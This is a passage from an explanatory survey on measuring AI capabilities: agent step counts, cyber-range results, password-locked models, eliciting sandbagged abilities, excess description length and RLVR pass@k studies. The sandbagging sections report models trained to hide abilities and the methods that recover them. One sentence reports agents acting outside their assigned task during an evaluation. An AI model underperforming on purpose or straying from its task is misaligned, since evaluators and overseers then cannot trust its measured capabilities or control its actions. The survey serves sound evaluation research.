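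This way of counting bits treats easy steps as hard. If almost every candidate would work, the agent needs no help, but taking the first one still counts as 1 bit and halves the estimate. An agent that almost never fails at any of twenty easy steps would get an estimate of about one in a million. The bit total therefore partly measures how many turns a task takes. Højmark and colleagues found that, on their ten tasks, the estimates were always too low and bore little relation to how often the agent succeeded.

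A tester could avoid that error by measuring what share of the candidates would make progress, but other problems would remain. One is that a task usually has several valid routes. Suppose 100 actions would work at some step, and the model samples each of them once in 1,024 tries. It then does something useful almost 10% of the time, which corresponds to 3.4 bits. An expert with one particular action in mind would count 10 bits.

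Because the steps are linked, the estimate can be too low or too high. An agent that succeeds at one step may be more likely than usual to succeed at the next, as in the example of the agent that sometimes understands its tools. But an expert who always selects tidy, sensible actions leaves the agent in a better position than it would have reached alone, which may make the next step look easier than it is.

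The total also depends on who is helping. One expert may steer the agent towards an approach it rarely starts with, while another accepts its usual approach and gives far less help. Experts can also reject an apparent mistake that the agent would have corrected two turns later.

Even with perfect measurements, the probability that an agent finishes a task by one particular route is only a lower bound on the probability that it finishes by some route. A high bit count is therefore weak evidence that the agent cannot do the task, because it may mean only that the agent is unlikely to do it the expert's way.

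### What a subtask score supports

A list of subtasks is a prompted option that gives the agent a whole plan. A good score is evidence that the agent can do the subtasks once someone has identified them. This may be all a tester needs to know, since a user with some expertise could also supply the plan.

An agent's subtask score can be much higher than its success rate on the whole task. Suppose a plan has five parts, and an agent can do each part 80% of the time when told what it is. Its subtask score is 80%, but if it needs all five parts and they are independent, it completes the plan in only 33% of runs (0.8⁵). Suppose also that, without the plan, it thinks of this approach in a quarter of its runs and fails in the rest. Its unprompted success rate is then about 8%.

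Now suppose that in the other three quarters of its runs the agent follows a plan of its own, which works 60% of the time. Its unprompted success rate is then 53%, well above the 33% it achieves when the tester makes it follow the official plan. The subtask score is 80% in both cases. That score overstates what the first agent can do alone, because the tester did the hard part by deciding what to do. Even the 33% for the complete official plan understates what the second agent can do, because its own plan works better.

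The obvious way to tell these agents apart is to run the same exercises with and without guidance, as Zhang and colleagues did, provided that both modes allow the same number of turns. Transcripts of the unguided runs would show whether the agent came up with the official plan, a different one or none. A tester could also vary how much help the guidance gives. An outline of the steps without answers, like the reminders to consider what each character knows, supplies the plan but leaves the agent to carry it out. A prepared starting position also supplies the results of earlier steps. An agent that improves with the outline had trouble planning, while one that improves only with the prepared positions had trouble carrying out the steps.

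### Long tasks without hints

Zhang and colleagues introduced subtasks because agents in 2024 could not complete many of their exercises. Leading models now finish much longer tasks unaided. According to the *Frontier AI Trends Report* from the UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI), the best models in late 2023 completed fewer than 5% of software tasks that would take a person at least an hour. By mid-2025 they completed more than 40%.

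AISI has also built a simulated company network called "The Last Ones", in which an attack has 32 steps and would take a human expert about 20 hours. AISI tested models on it with its American counterpart, the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI). *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026) reports that by August 2026, four publicly released closed models had finished all 32 steps, and the two most reliable did so in 6 and 7 of 10 attempts. In May, AISI had reported that a version of Anthropic's Mythos Preview also completed a second simulation, "Cooling Tower", in 3 of 10 attempts, which no earlier model had done.

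These runs still include some help. The agent starts with access to the network, and "The Last Ones" was built with a route for it to find. The simulation also has no defenders and no penalty for setting off alarms. Success shows that an agent can devise and carry out a very long plan by itself under those conditions.

Testers still count steps, mainly to compare models that do not finish. Kimi K3, from the Chinese company Moonshot AI, reached step 17 on average and finished once in ten attempts. On another benchmark, which has 41 tasks and scores progress through successive stages, it scored 32% without reaching the highest stage on any task. The leading models reached that stage on 20 tasks on average. Partial scores can rank models, but the 32% overstates how often Kimi K3 reaches the final stage.

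A step count also doesn't show why an agent stopped. GLM-5.2, another open model, kept pace with a stronger model up to step 11 of "The Last Ones" and then stalled. AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* points out that the model may have lacked the skill for one step or been unable to keep up a long plan. A tester could use the older methods to help tell these apart, by restarting the agent just past the obstacle. If it carried on for many more steps, the single step was probably the problem. If it soon stalled again, the cause was more likely a more general weakness.

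Newer tests may have no official list of steps to count. AISI's hardest simulation, Zero Energy, has stronger security and no deliberately planted route. AISI's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (December 2026) reported that both OpenAI models solved it in every completed run without human help, while the earlier GPT-5.6 Sol had never solved it. Because the successful models found routes the designers had not planted, milestones based on a route the designers had in mind could have missed much of this progress. Højmark and colleagues measured this error on much simpler tasks.

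Agents still fail many tasks when they work unaided. The testing company Irregular gives agents a security goal on real products, without planting a flaw or defining a route. In Irregular's *Assessing GPT-6 Astra*, the model succeeded on 63% of the easy challenges, up from 14% for GPT-5.6 Sol, and on 30% of the medium ones, up from 15%. Agents that choose their own route may also leave the exercise altogether. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) reports that OpenAI's agents pursued courses of action outside the assigned task during an evaluation in July 2026. A score on the set exercise did not describe those actions.

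## Password-locked models, where the hidden ability is known in advance

On average, Kimi K3 stopped at step 17 of its simulated attack, and nobody knows how much further it would have gone with a better prompt or scaffold. Testers of ordinary models always have this problem. If rewriting a prompt raises a score from 40% to 55%, the model's best possible score might be 57% or 95%, so the tester cannot tell whether the new prompt brought out nearly all of the hidden ability or only a small part of it.

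Researchers can avoid the problem by building a model whose ability they already know. Greenblatt, Roger and colleagues (2024), in *Stress-Testing Capability Elicitation With Password-Locked Models*, trained models to do a task well only when a password is in the prompt. The score with the password shows what the model can do. The researchers then put the password aside and tried to reach that score by other means. If the model scores l without the password, u with it and e after some method of elicitation, then

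$$\text{share of the gap recovered}=\frac{e-l}{u-l}$$

If a method raises a model's score from 20% to 60%, and the password would have raised it to 70%, the method has recovered 80% of the gap. The share exceeds 100% if the method does better than the password.

### Building the lock

Greenblatt and colleagues say that a model has a capability if some "reasonable" prompt would make it perform well, meaning a prompt that does not itself supply the capability. For example, a reasonable prompt could ask the model to imitate a professional translator, but could not give it a French–English dictionary. This excludes prompts that teach the model the capability, which Harding and Sharadin's definition allows, though testers must still judge which prompts are reasonable. A capability is hidden from people who don't know any prompt that brings it out.

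For the coding task, the researchers fine-tuned a 7-billion-parameter DeepSeek model on GPT-4's solutions to get a strong model. They also trained a much smaller model, Pythia-1B, to imitate the strong one, so that it would at least attempt the problems. Then they trained the original DeepSeek model on both sets of answers. It learned to answer like the strong model when the prompt contained the password ("This problem is quite special, read it carefully!") and like the weak one otherwise.

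They locked models in a similar way on three other tasks, so that the full set was:

- writing programs, with 3,837 problems that GPT-4 could solve;
- competition mathematics, with the 12,500 problems of MATH;
- explaining what is wrong with a faulty program, with 3,726 examples;
- answering multiple-choice questions, with 15,439 from MMLU.

All the locked models had about 7 billion parameters. The researchers set aside separate problems for locking, for elicitation and for the final test.

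### How few demonstrations sufficed

The main elicitation method was supervised fine-tuning, which trains a model to reproduce examples of good answers, called demonstrations. On tasks with long written answers, a single demonstration often recovered most of the hidden performance, and 512 demonstrations did little better than four. MMLU required a few hundred demonstrations. When there was only one demonstration, the model trained on it at least 256 times. The researchers used test scores to choose how long to train, which slightly inflates the results.

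Demonstrations from one part of a task could also unlock other parts. After training on 512 problems from one area of mathematics, such as algebra, a model did as well on the other areas as if it had trained on a mixture of all of them. Training on problems of one difficulty level also unlocked the other levels. When one model was locked on both code and mathematics, demonstrations of either task helped to unlock the other. On MMLU, the transfer varied by subject. Transfer still occurred when each area had its own password, although those locks hid the ability less well.

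Greenblatt and colleagues suggest that training a model to answer correctly in one subject tends to bring out correct answers in others because correctness in general is more salient to the model than correctness in a single subject, such as biology.

### When good demonstrations are missing

Poor demonstrations limited how much ability fine-tuning could recover, no matter how many were used. Locked models fine-tuned on answers from Llama 7B, an early open model from Meta, ended up better than Llama but often far below their own scores with the password. Greenblatt and colleagues note that Anthropic had tested Claude 3 for dangerous capabilities by fine-tuning it on demonstrations from an earlier Claude. That procedure might have missed anything Claude 3 could do that the earlier model couldn't.

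When the task was explaining faulty programs, fine-tuning did not restore the full score even with correct demonstrations. Reinforcement learning had made the strong model for that task better than a model trained on the reference explanations. Fine-tuning restored the full score only when the demonstrations came from the strong model itself.

The researchers also tried reinforcement learning, which needs someone to recognise a good answer but not to write one. In one version, expert iteration, the locked model made 640 attempts per round without the password. The researchers trained it on 64 of these, choosing correct answers first and filling any remaining places with random wrong ones, and repeated this for 50 rounds. A model that is right 5% of the time would start with about 32 correct answers among the 64. One that is right 0.1% of the time would find a correct answer in fewer than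 half of its early rounds.

Reinforcement learning recovered most of the hidden performance on programming and on explaining faults when the locked model's weak answers were right often enough. It did much worse on mathematics when the locked model imitated Pythia-1B, which is very bad at math. Briefly fine-tuning the model on mediocre demonstrations first often helped, because it gave the model more correct answers to learn from.

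These weaknesses matter most if a model can do something better than any available expert. Nobody could then write demonstrations as good as the model's best work, so testers would have to rely on reinforcement learning, which would require them to still be able to tell which answers were good.

### The Elicitation Game

Hofstätter, van der Weij and colleagues (2025), in *The Elicitation Game*, compared more methods on two kinds of lock. The first was a password lock like those above. The second added circuit-breaking, which trains a model's internal signals, as well as its output, to differ when the password is absent. The researchers expected this to make the ability harder to recover.

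They tried five main methods:

- few-shot prompting, which puts several solved examples before the question;
- prefilling, which writes the first words of the model's answer and lets the model continue;
- activation steering, which changes the model's internal signals, known as activations, while it is producing an answer;
- anti-refusal training, which fine-tunes the model to answer requests it would normally refuse;
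- fine-tuning on correct answers to the task itself.

Prompting worked for both kinds of lock on multiple-choice questions from WMDP, a benchmark of knowledge related to weapons of mass destruction. The circuit-broken models' ability was somewhat harder to elicit, but combining few-shot prompting with prefilling still worked quite well. Steering failed. On programming problems, only the two kinds of training brought out the circuit-broken models' ability, possibly because the model has to keep performing well over hundreds of word pieces to write a program, rather than get a single letter right.

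Hofstätter and colleagues therefore recommend fine-tuning on the task where possible, anti-refusal training if good demonstrations are unavailable, and a combination of prompting methods if the tester cannot train the model. Anti-refusal training may not work on every model. In *Auditing Games for Sandbagging* (Taylor, Black and colleagues, 2025), it did not improve the performance of models with hidden abilities, but one correct demonstration of the task fully restored their performance.

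The ranking of the prompting methods also depends on how thoroughly the researchers trained the lock. One of the creators of the earlier password-locked models commented that the ordinary locks in *The Elicitation Game* were much weaker than theirs. Neither few-shot prompting nor basic jailbreaks had improved the earlier locked mathematics model. But Greenblatt and colleagues had called these earlier models a poor fit for testing prompts, because they had made no special effort to make them resist jailbreaks. A prompt that works on a weakly locked model may fail on a strongly locked one, and neither result shows how common strong locks are outside the laboratory.

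### A second look at steering

Steering's failure turned out to depend on the method. In *Reference-Grafting Matches Fine-Tuning at Eliciting Sandbagged Capabilities*, Le, Tan and Williams-King (2026) took the average difference between a model's activations with and without the password as a direction. Each activation's position along that direction is a single number. Earlier steering added a fixed amount to the activations, whereas Le and colleagues set this number to its typical value when the password is present, in a few selected layers.

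In one small model, this number was −28 without the password and +68 with it. Accuracy stayed low until the number had moved about 60% of the way from −28 to +68, then rose sharply. Setting the number to zero moves it only 29% of the way, so this usually fails. That helps explain why less exact steering recovered so little.

The new method recovered these shares of the gap:

- 94% to 101% on multiple-choice questions, in eleven locked models with 1.5 to 32 billion parameters;
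- 94% and 99% on multiple-choice questions in two locked Mistral models released with *The Elicitation Game*, but only 44% in a locked Gemma model;
- 92% to 105% on programming problems, in three models that specialise in code;
- 39% on programming problems, in one general-purpose model.

On the same eleven models, fine-tuning recovered 90% to 103% of the hidden ability, and adding random noise recovered at most 3%. The two successful methods are therefore about equally good at recovering an ability hidden behind a password.

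A tester who doesn't know the password gains much less from steering. The method needs a few examples of the model performing honestly to find both the direction and the value to set, and in the main experiments those examples came from prompts with the password. Without the password, Le and colleagues recovered only about 28% of the gap on WMDP. *Eliciting sandbagged LLM capability via structural interventions on attention-head functional networks* (2026) also notes that an evaluator who has the password doesn't need elicitation, and it uses prefilled answers in place of honest ones.

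However, the honest examples can come from a different task. Answers to school science questions, collected with the password, were enough to recover about 90% of the hidden performance on WMDP. A tester who can get honest answers to harmless questions might therefore be able to recover a hidden ability on dangerous ones. This transfer worked only if the same kind of training or prompting had hidden the model's ability on both tasks.

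On a circuit-broken model that Le and colleagues built themselves, steering made performance slightly worse, and no method they tried, including fine-tuning, recovered more than 19% of the gap. Fine-tuning worked better in *The Elicitation Game*. The two teams trained different models on different tasks, so the difference may come from the details of the lock.

The multiple-choice score for the released circuit-broken model was also misleading. Steering seemed to recover 89% of the gap when judged by the answer letter alone. The model's internal signals favoured the right letter, but much of the text it wrote freely was incoherent, and Le and colleagues put the real recovery at 35%.

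### Whether a locked ability resembles an unused one

The main objection to all these experiments is that an ability researchers have deliberately locked may behave differently from one a model has never shown. Greenblatt and colleagues give several reasons to think the locked ability is easier to recover. They had trained their models specifically to do the task well, so good answers were probably more salient than in an ordinary model. The lock may be a simple rule that checks for the password, and a little training can switch off such a rule. The weak answers also imitated strong ones, which gave reinforcement learning a starting point.

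A better prompt might, however, be enough to reveal a hidden ability in an ordinary model. Training pushed the password-locked models away from good answers whenever the password was missing, whereas an ordinary model may have an ability that nothing suppresses and nobody has asked for. On MMLU, for example, the researchers trained the locked model to give weak answers even when the prompt included a correctly solved example, so few-shot prompting had little chance of working.

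Greenblatt and colleagues tested one version of the objection, that a lock added late in training is superficial. They trained very small models (18 million parameters) to apply 32 simple functions to short lists of numbers. Without the password, a model was supposed to leave out half of the functions. Some models learned the task first and the lock afterwards, while others learned both together from the start. Those locked from the start took two to four times as many demonstrations to unlock. They still needed only a small number, but the difference suggests that the larger experiments made elicitation look somewhat easier than it is.

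In another check, the researchers replaced the password with the language and notation of the problem. The model answered well in English and badly in Spanish with plain-text formulas. A few good Spanish demonstrations were again enough to bring out the hidden ability, so the results don't depend on a literal password.

Neither check shows how an ordinary unused ability would respond. Greenblatt and colleagues acknowledge that their results are less informative about accidental under-elicitation than about deliberate sandbagging. Even for sandbagging, Taylor and colleagues warn that hidden abilities may be easier to elicit from password-locked models than from models that sandbag without being trained to.

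The failures are better evidence about ordinary models than the successes. If poor demonstrations cannot recover an ability that researchers know is present and have made salient, a tester has little reason to trust such demonstrations to reveal abilities in an ordinary model. Success with one good demonstration shows only that fine-tuning can work this well in favourable conditions.

### Revealing an ability or teaching it

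Fine-tuning can also raise a score by teaching the model something new, in which case the higher score is little evidence of what the model could do before. Evaluators can rule this out for a password-locked model because the password shows that the ability was already there, but they have no such check for an ordinary model. *Excess Description Length of Learning Generalizable Predictors* (Donoway, Joren and colleagues, 2026) points out that a model with a hidden ability and a model without that ability can get the same score before training, and both can improve with more data.

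The type of training also does not show whether a model already had an ability or learned it during that training. *On Distinguishing Capability Elicitation from Capability Creation in Post-Training* (2026) argues that supervised fine-tuning, with good enough demonstrations, may teach a model behaviour it would never have produced by itself.

The number of examples is easier to use as evidence. One solved problem cannot contain the knowledge needed for thousands of different problems, so a large gain from it suggests that the model already had most of that knowledge. Needing many examples doesn't show that the ability was missing, since the locked MMLU models needed hundreds although they had the ability all along. Greenblatt and colleagues think they needed so many because a one-letter answer contains less information than a long written answer and is easier to memorise.

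Harding and Sharadin suggested another possible sign of a hidden ability, which is that little compute is needed to train the model to show it. Each supervised run in the password experiments took around an hour on one processor, and most of that time went to testing the model afterwards. But some new things also take little compute to teach, such as the meaning of an invented word. Low training compute is therefore evidence of a hidden ability only if teaching the same skill to a model that lacks it would take much more.

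In the password experiments, Pythia-1B was still a weak programmer after training on the strong model's answers to almost 400 coding problems, a tenth of the total. But a single demonstration restored most of the locked model's ability. The comparison is imperfect because the locked model was seven times as large and may simply have learned faster.

If a model's improvement transfers to tasks it was not trained on, the improvement is harder to explain as teaching. Demonstrations of algebra contain little geometry, so if they restore a model's geometry score, the model probably learned geometry in earlier training. A tester still has to check that the model did not just learn something common to both tasks, such as how to lay out an answer. A lack of transfer is weaker evidence, because Taylor and colleagues found almost none in a model that hid its ability on only one task. They also found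 that a demonstration sometimes improved models that were hiding nothing, so improvement after training does not show that a model was hiding an ability.

Knowledge of single facts shows a similar pattern. *Latent Knowledge as a Predictor of Fact Acquisition* (2026) fine-tuned models to match medical terms with their catalogue identifiers. The models learned the pairs more accurately when they had already shown some latent knowledge of them. Training may have strengthened weak associations instead of creating them, though the paper calls this explanation speculative.

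Researchers can also limit how much of the model they change. *Quantifying Elicitation of Latent Capabilities in Language Models* reports that training only 10 to 100 randomly chosen parameters recovered up to half of the performance gap between an original model and a fully fine-tuned one. Training a few thousand to tens of thousands recovered 95%. At 32 bits each, 100 parameters can store 3,200 bits, or about 400 characters of plain text. That is far too little to describe how to do most of the tasks used to test language models, but it may be enough to select an ability the model already has.

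### Measuring how much a model learned

Donoway and colleagues propose to measure directly how much useful information a model takes from its training examples. Before the model trains on each example, they record how surprising it finds the correct answer. An answer to which it gives probability p costs $\log_2(1/p)$ bits, the same unit as for an expert's help to an agent. After training, they measure the average cost of answers to new questions. The difference is what they call the excess description length, or EDL:

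$$\text{EDL}=\sum_{i=1}^{n}\log_2\frac{1}{p_i}-n\,L_{\text{test}}$$

Here $p_i$ is the probability the model assigns to the i-th correct answer just before training on it, $n$ is the number of examples, and $L_{\text{test}}$ is the final model's average loss per new answer.

Suppose two models train on 1,000 questions with four options each. Both start by guessing, with a loss of 2 bits per answer, and both end with a loss of 0.2 bits. The first reaches 0.2 after five examples, so its EDL is 5 × 1.8 = 9 bits. The second improves steadily over all 1,000, so its excess loss averages 0.9 bits per example and its EDL is about 900 bits. The two models have the same scores before and after training, but the second had to absorb about a hundred times as much information.

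The measure also helps explain why one demonstration can be enough. Donoway and colleagues give the example of the question "What is 2 + 2?", where "4", "2 × 2" and "a simple addition problem" are all possible replies. A model that can produce any of them lacks only information about which kind the tester wants, and one demonstration may provide it.

As the training set grows, the information gained per example should fall steadily if training reveals an existing ability, but it may rise at first if training teaches a new one. This is because a skill with many parts becomes useful only after the model has learned most of them. Answer formats can obscure the difference, since a model quickly learns to begin with "The answer is", which looks like a burst of learning. To avoid this, Donoway and colleagues recommend scoring only the answer itself. They also warn that EDL depends on the training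 procedure, so comparisons should keep the procedure fixed.

Early experiments support the distinction between teaching a model an ability and revealing one it already has. *Bits That Count* measured EDL on tasks that included arithmetic, reading comprehension and science questions. In many cases, a few bits from a single example unlocked a large part of a model's maximum performance. Teaching took orders of magnitude more information than revealing to reach a comparable level.

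Such a comparison would be circular if the researchers had decided which abilities were hidden by looking at how fast the models learned. Donoway and colleagues avoided this by first teaching models a skill, such as multiplication in one notation, so that the ability was known in advance, much as it is in a password-locked model. They then measured how much information the models needed to do a related task. The earlier teaching reduced that amount by a factor of roughly 10 to 100.

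Their analysis covers only supervised fine-tuning. Reinforcement learning is harder to classify because the model learns from its own attempts, all of which it could already produce with some probability. *On Distinguishing Capability Elicitation from Capability Creation in Post-Training* argues that if this training keeps a model close to its original behaviour, it may only make existing successes more frequent.

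## Repeated sampling and reinforcement learning on mathematics problems

If reinforcement learning only makes existing successes more frequent, a model given enough attempts should solve the same problems before training as after. Researchers have tested this mainly on mathematics, because software can check the answers. They usually start from a base model, which has learned to predict text but had no further training. During training, the model makes several attempts at each problem, and software gives each attempt a reward of 1 if the final answer is right and 0 if it is wrong. Researchers call this method reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards (RLVR).

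Most of these studies use an algorithm called GRPO, which compares each attempt with the others at the same problem. How strongly training encourages or discourages attempt i depends on its advantage:

$$A_i=\frac{r_i-\text{mean}(r)}{\text{standard deviation}(r)}$$

If two of eight attempts are right, the right ones have an advantage of about 1.7 and the wrong ones about −0.6. If all eight are wrong, every reward equals the average and the model learns nothing from that problem. So, as with the password-locked models, RLVR should work best on problems a model can already solve sometimes.

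### Success in k attempts

Pass@k is the chance that at least one of k attempts at a problem succeeds. A tester could estimate pass@5 by making five attempts and checking whether any succeeded, but the result would depend heavily on luck. OpenAI's Codex paper introduced a steadier method. The tester draws a larger number of samples, n, counts the successes, c, and works out the chance that k samples picked from the n would include a success:

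$$\text{pass@}k=1-\frac{\binom{n-c}{k}}{\binom{n}{k}}$$

The two bracketed terms count the ways to choose k samples from the failures and from all n samples. If two of ten samples succeed, 56 of the 252 possible sets of five contain only failures, so pass@5 is 78%. A benchmark's score is the average over its problems.

Which of two models has the higher pass@k can depend on k. Suppose model X solves half the problems 80% of the time and never solves the rest, while model Y solves each problem 5% of the time. At one attempt, X leads by 40% to 5%. Y takes the lead at 14 attempts and is ahead by about 99% to 50% at 100, because more attempts don't help X with the problems it never solves.

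X is more useful to someone who can't check the answers. Y may be better for a programmer who can run tests on every attempt, or for an agent that notices its mistakes and tries again.

### Base models overtake their trained versions

Yue, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs*, found that RLVR makes models more like X. Their mathematics experiments used Alibaba's Qwen2.5 with 7, 14 and 32 billion parameters, the mathematical version Qwen2.5-Math-7B, and Meta's Llama 3.1 8B. The six benchmarks ranged from GSM8K, a set of school word problems, to AIME24, the 30 problems of a 2024 American competition. The researchers drew up to 1,024 samples per problem.

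The trained models did better with one attempt per problem, but as the number of attempts rose into the tens or hundreds, the base models caught up and passed them on every benchmark. On Minerva, which includes many physics problems, the 32-billion-parameter base model was about 9 points ahead at 128 attempts. The starting models also overtook the trained ones on programming problems and problems that included pictures, although these starting models had already had some further training.

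On AIME24, the 7-billion-parameter base model solved 23 of the 30 problems at least once. Its trained version solved 19, all of which the base model also solved. Yue and colleagues found that the base model assigned high probability to the trained model's solutions, which suggests that the base model could have written them, but they checked only two problems.

They followed one model through training and tested it on 821 competition problems that it had not trained on:

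| Training steps | Solved at one attempt | Solved within 256 attempts |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 10.2% | 69.1% |
| 150 | 25.1% | 68.3% |
| 300 | 27.1% | 66.6% |
| 450 | 28.3% | 63.9% |

Most of the single-attempt gain came in the first 150 steps, during which coverage fell very little. Three of the six training algorithms the researchers compared ended slightly above the base model at 256 attempts. The loss of coverage is clear only after longer training. The early near-tie is still what we would expect if training had changed how often the model used its methods without giving it new ones.

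A later paper, *When RLVR Shrinks the Reasoning Boundary* (2026), proposes that training helps on problems where the model's most common answer is already correct, and can hurt on problems where the correct answer is present but less common than a wrong one.

Distillation, which trains a model on a stronger model's written solutions, had a different effect. A distilled version of Qwen2.5-Math-7B scored well above the base model across the whole range of k. The stronger model's solutions contain methods that the smaller model might never have tried.

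### Rewards that contain no information

Shao, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Spurious Rewards*, replaced the correct rewards with worse ones. Qwen2.5-Math-7B started at 49.4% on MATH-500, a set of 500 competition problems. Its score rose by

- 29.1 points when they rewarded correct answers;
- 24.1 points when they rewarded only certain incorrect answers;
- 21.4 points when they assigned rewards at random;
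- 13.8 points when they rewarded any answer in the requested format.

The model's use of Python code helps explain this. It initially wrote code in 65% of its solutions, although it could not run the code and had to predict the output itself. Solutions with code were right 60.9% of the time and those without it 28.0%, which together give the starting score (0.65 × 60.9 + 0.35 × 28.0 = 49.4). Training with random rewards eventually raised the share of solutions with code to 95.6%. If both success rates had stayed the same, this would have raised the score to about 59.5%, which accounts for roughly half of the gain. Other behaviour must have changed too, and Shao and colleagues mention that the model also repeated itself less.

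The ordinary Qwen2.5-7B, by contrast, used code in 92.2% of its solutions but did better without it. Nearly all of its improvement came from problems on which it switched from code to words.

A prompt could produce part of the same effect. The researchers forced each model to begin its solution with "Let's solve this using Python."

| Model | Usual prompt | Forced to begin with Python |
|---|---|---|
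| Qwen2.5-Math-7B | 49.4% | 64.4% |
| Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B | 36.2% | 60.4% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 41.6% | 22.2% |
| Llama 3.1 8B Instruct | 36.8% | 15.2% |
| OLMo 2 7B | 9.0% | 7.8% |

Adding one sentence to the prompt raised Qwen2.5-Math-7B's score by 15 points without any training, but the same sentence more than halved Llama's score. A tester who used it on every model would therefore have badly underestimated some of them.

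Llama 3 and OLMo 2, an open model family from the Allen Institute for AI, mostly did not improve with the spurious rewards, and some versions got worse. The two OLMo models improved substantially only when the rewards were correct. Llama never wrote code for these problems before training, so training had no coding habit to strengthen.

Random rewards should cancel out on average, but Shao and colleagues trace their effect to clipping, a part of GRPO. Clipping stops training from pushing a word piece's probability up once it has risen a certain proportion above its starting value, or down once it has fallen by the same proportion. With a limit of 20%, a word piece that starts at 50% has limits of 40% and 60%. One that starts at 85% has limits of 68% and 102%, and it can never reach the upper one because no probability exceeds 100%. Training can therefore keep pushing it up, which strengthens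 whatever the model was already likely to write. When the researchers removed clipping, random rewards no longer gave a consistent improvement.

### Remembered answers

Qwen may also have seen the test problems before. Wu, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Reasoning or Memorization?*, gave models the first 60% of each MATH-500 problem and let them continue. Qwen2.5-Math-7B reproduced the rest of the problem word for word for 54.6% of them, and gave the right answer to 53.6% of these incomplete problems. The figures for Llama 3.1 8B were 3.8% and 2.4%. On a benchmark released after the Qwen models, Qwen completed none of the problems word for word.

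Wu and colleagues then generated new arithmetic problems, which no model could have memorised, and repeated the training. Correct rewards improved Qwen steadily, while random rewards made its training unstable and brought no reliable gain. With correct rewards, Qwen's score also rose above the best of 16 attempts by the original model, though 16 is a small number for judging what the original could do.

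Memorisation and the model's habit of using code could both have contributed to the gains on MATH-500. Shao and colleagues found that Qwen2.5-Math-7B still answered correctly when they changed the numbers in familiar problems, which it could not have done by recalling memorised answers. But it stopped using code when they retold the problems with a different story, so the familiar wording may have prompted it to use code as well as to recall answers.

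Researchers have not settled how to explain the gains from random rewards. *Checking the Checkers* (2026) lists three competing explanations (clipping, contamination and the model's starting strength) and notes that the experiments differ in their prompts and settings. In the 2026 revision of their abstract, Shao and colleagues warn that large gains from random rewards do not necessarily reflect a real improvement in capability.

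The starting score is also doubtful. According to the team's post *Spurious Rewards and Spurious Prompts*, an irrelevant prompt raised Qwen2.5-Math-7B's MATH-500 score by 19.4 points over the default prompt, almost as much as random rewards did. Wu and colleagues found that Qwen base models did much worse with the official chat format than without it. A training gain measured from such a low score may mostly make up for a bad prompt. Chandak, Goel and Prabhu therefore argue that a model trained to reason better should at least beat its base model when the base model is given a few worked examples or asked to reason step by step.

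### Better samples from the base model

Karan and Du (2025), in *Reasoning with Sampling*, tried to match RLVR without training at all. If training mostly makes a base model's likeliest solutions even likelier, software can do that directly when it draws samples. Their target gives each complete solution x a new probability based on its old one:

$$p_{\text{new}}(x)\propto p(x)^{4}$$

A solution that was twice as likely as another becomes sixteen times as likely.

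Low-temperature sampling, a common shortcut, applies the power to one word piece at a time, which gives different results from applying it to complete solutions. Suppose a model has three possible solutions. One starts with A and has a probability of 40%, and two start with B and have probabilities of 30% each. Low-temperature sampling applies the power to the probabilities of the openings, 40% for A and 60% for B, so it starts with A only 16% of the time. Applying the power to complete solutions gives the one starting with A 61% of the time, because it is the most likely single solution.

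Nobody can compute the new probability of every possible solution, so Karan and Du approximate it by having the model revise its solutions. The model writes a stretch of text, then rewrites it from a randomly chosen point. Software accepts or rejects the rewrite based on the probabilities the model assigns to the old and new versions. The procedure repeats this revision ten times per stretch, never checks whether the answer is right, and uses about nine times as many tokens as ordinary sampling.

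Their results on MATH-500 were:

| Model | Ordinary sampling | Low temperature | Karan and Du's method | After RLVR |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-Math-7B | 49.6% | 69.0% | 74.8% | 78.5% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 49.8% | 62.8% | 70.6% | 74.0% |
| Phi-3.5-mini | 40.0% | 47.8% | 50.8% | 40.6% |

For both Qwen models, lowering the temperature alone achieved more than half of RLVR's gain, and the new method added most of the rest. The new method also beat RLVR on Phi-3.5-mini, a small Microsoft model, but that result means less because RLVR had barely improved the model. It beat RLVR on programming problems too, though the RLVR models had trained only on mathematics. Karan and Du's samples stayed varied, and at large k they solved as many MATH-500 problems as the base model's ordinary samples.

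Contamination is a problem here too, because a model gives high probability to solutions it remembers. *What RL Brings to Reasoning* (2026) tested the method on AIME problems with a newer base model, Qwen3-4B. The model solved 13.8% of the 2025 problems with the method and 13.3% when it chose the most likely token at each step. On problems from 2022 to 2024, it solved 10.0% with the method and 11.1% without it. The method's success on MATH-500 may therefore not extend to harder or less familiar problems.

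### Guessing at large k

Every AIME answer is a whole number from 0 to 999. A program that picked numbers at random would have a 64% chance of getting the right answer at least once in 1,024 attempts. Models guess better than that because they can often rule out most of the range. A high pass@1,024 on AIME is therefore weak evidence of mathematical ability unless someone reads the solutions.

Wen, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards Implicitly Incentivizes Correct Reasoning in Base LLMs*, counted an attempt as a success only if both its reasoning and its final answer were correct. They compared Qwen2.5-32B with a version trained by RLVR, and had another model check each solution several times. The base model caught up on ordinary pass@k as k grew, as Yue and colleagues had found. The trained model stayed ahead on the stricter measure at every k up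 to 1,024 on AIME 2024 and 2025. The difference was less clear on two easier benchmarks, and there was no improvement on Minerva.

Yue and colleagues anticipated the objection that a model can reach a correct answer by luck, so they read solutions by hand. The base model had solved 25 of the hardest GSM8K problems, and it had at least one sound solution for 24 of them. On AIME24, the base model had a sound solution for five of the six problems they could judge, and the trained model for four of six. They also point out that a program is unlikely to pass all its tests by luck, and the base models overtook the trained ones on programming too.

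The hand checks show that base models sometimes solve hard problems properly, but they cover too few problems to rule out an advantage for the trained model. The two teams also checked different models. Wen and colleagues used a larger one with a more demanding training recipe, which may have taught it more. Their automatic checker was trained on solutions from a model that had been trained to reason at length, so it could have graded the base model's style more harshly, although the researchers confirmed some of its judgements by hand.

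RLVR rewards only the final answer, so it does not guarantee sound reasoning. Wen and colleagues found that late in their own training run, the model answered most of the easy training questions correctly, but a substantial fraction of these correct answers still came with flawed reasoning. *The Unlearnability Phenomenon in RLVR for Language Models* (2026) describes hard problems on which a model reaches the right answer by poor reasoning that does not improve with training.

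### Problems the base model never solved

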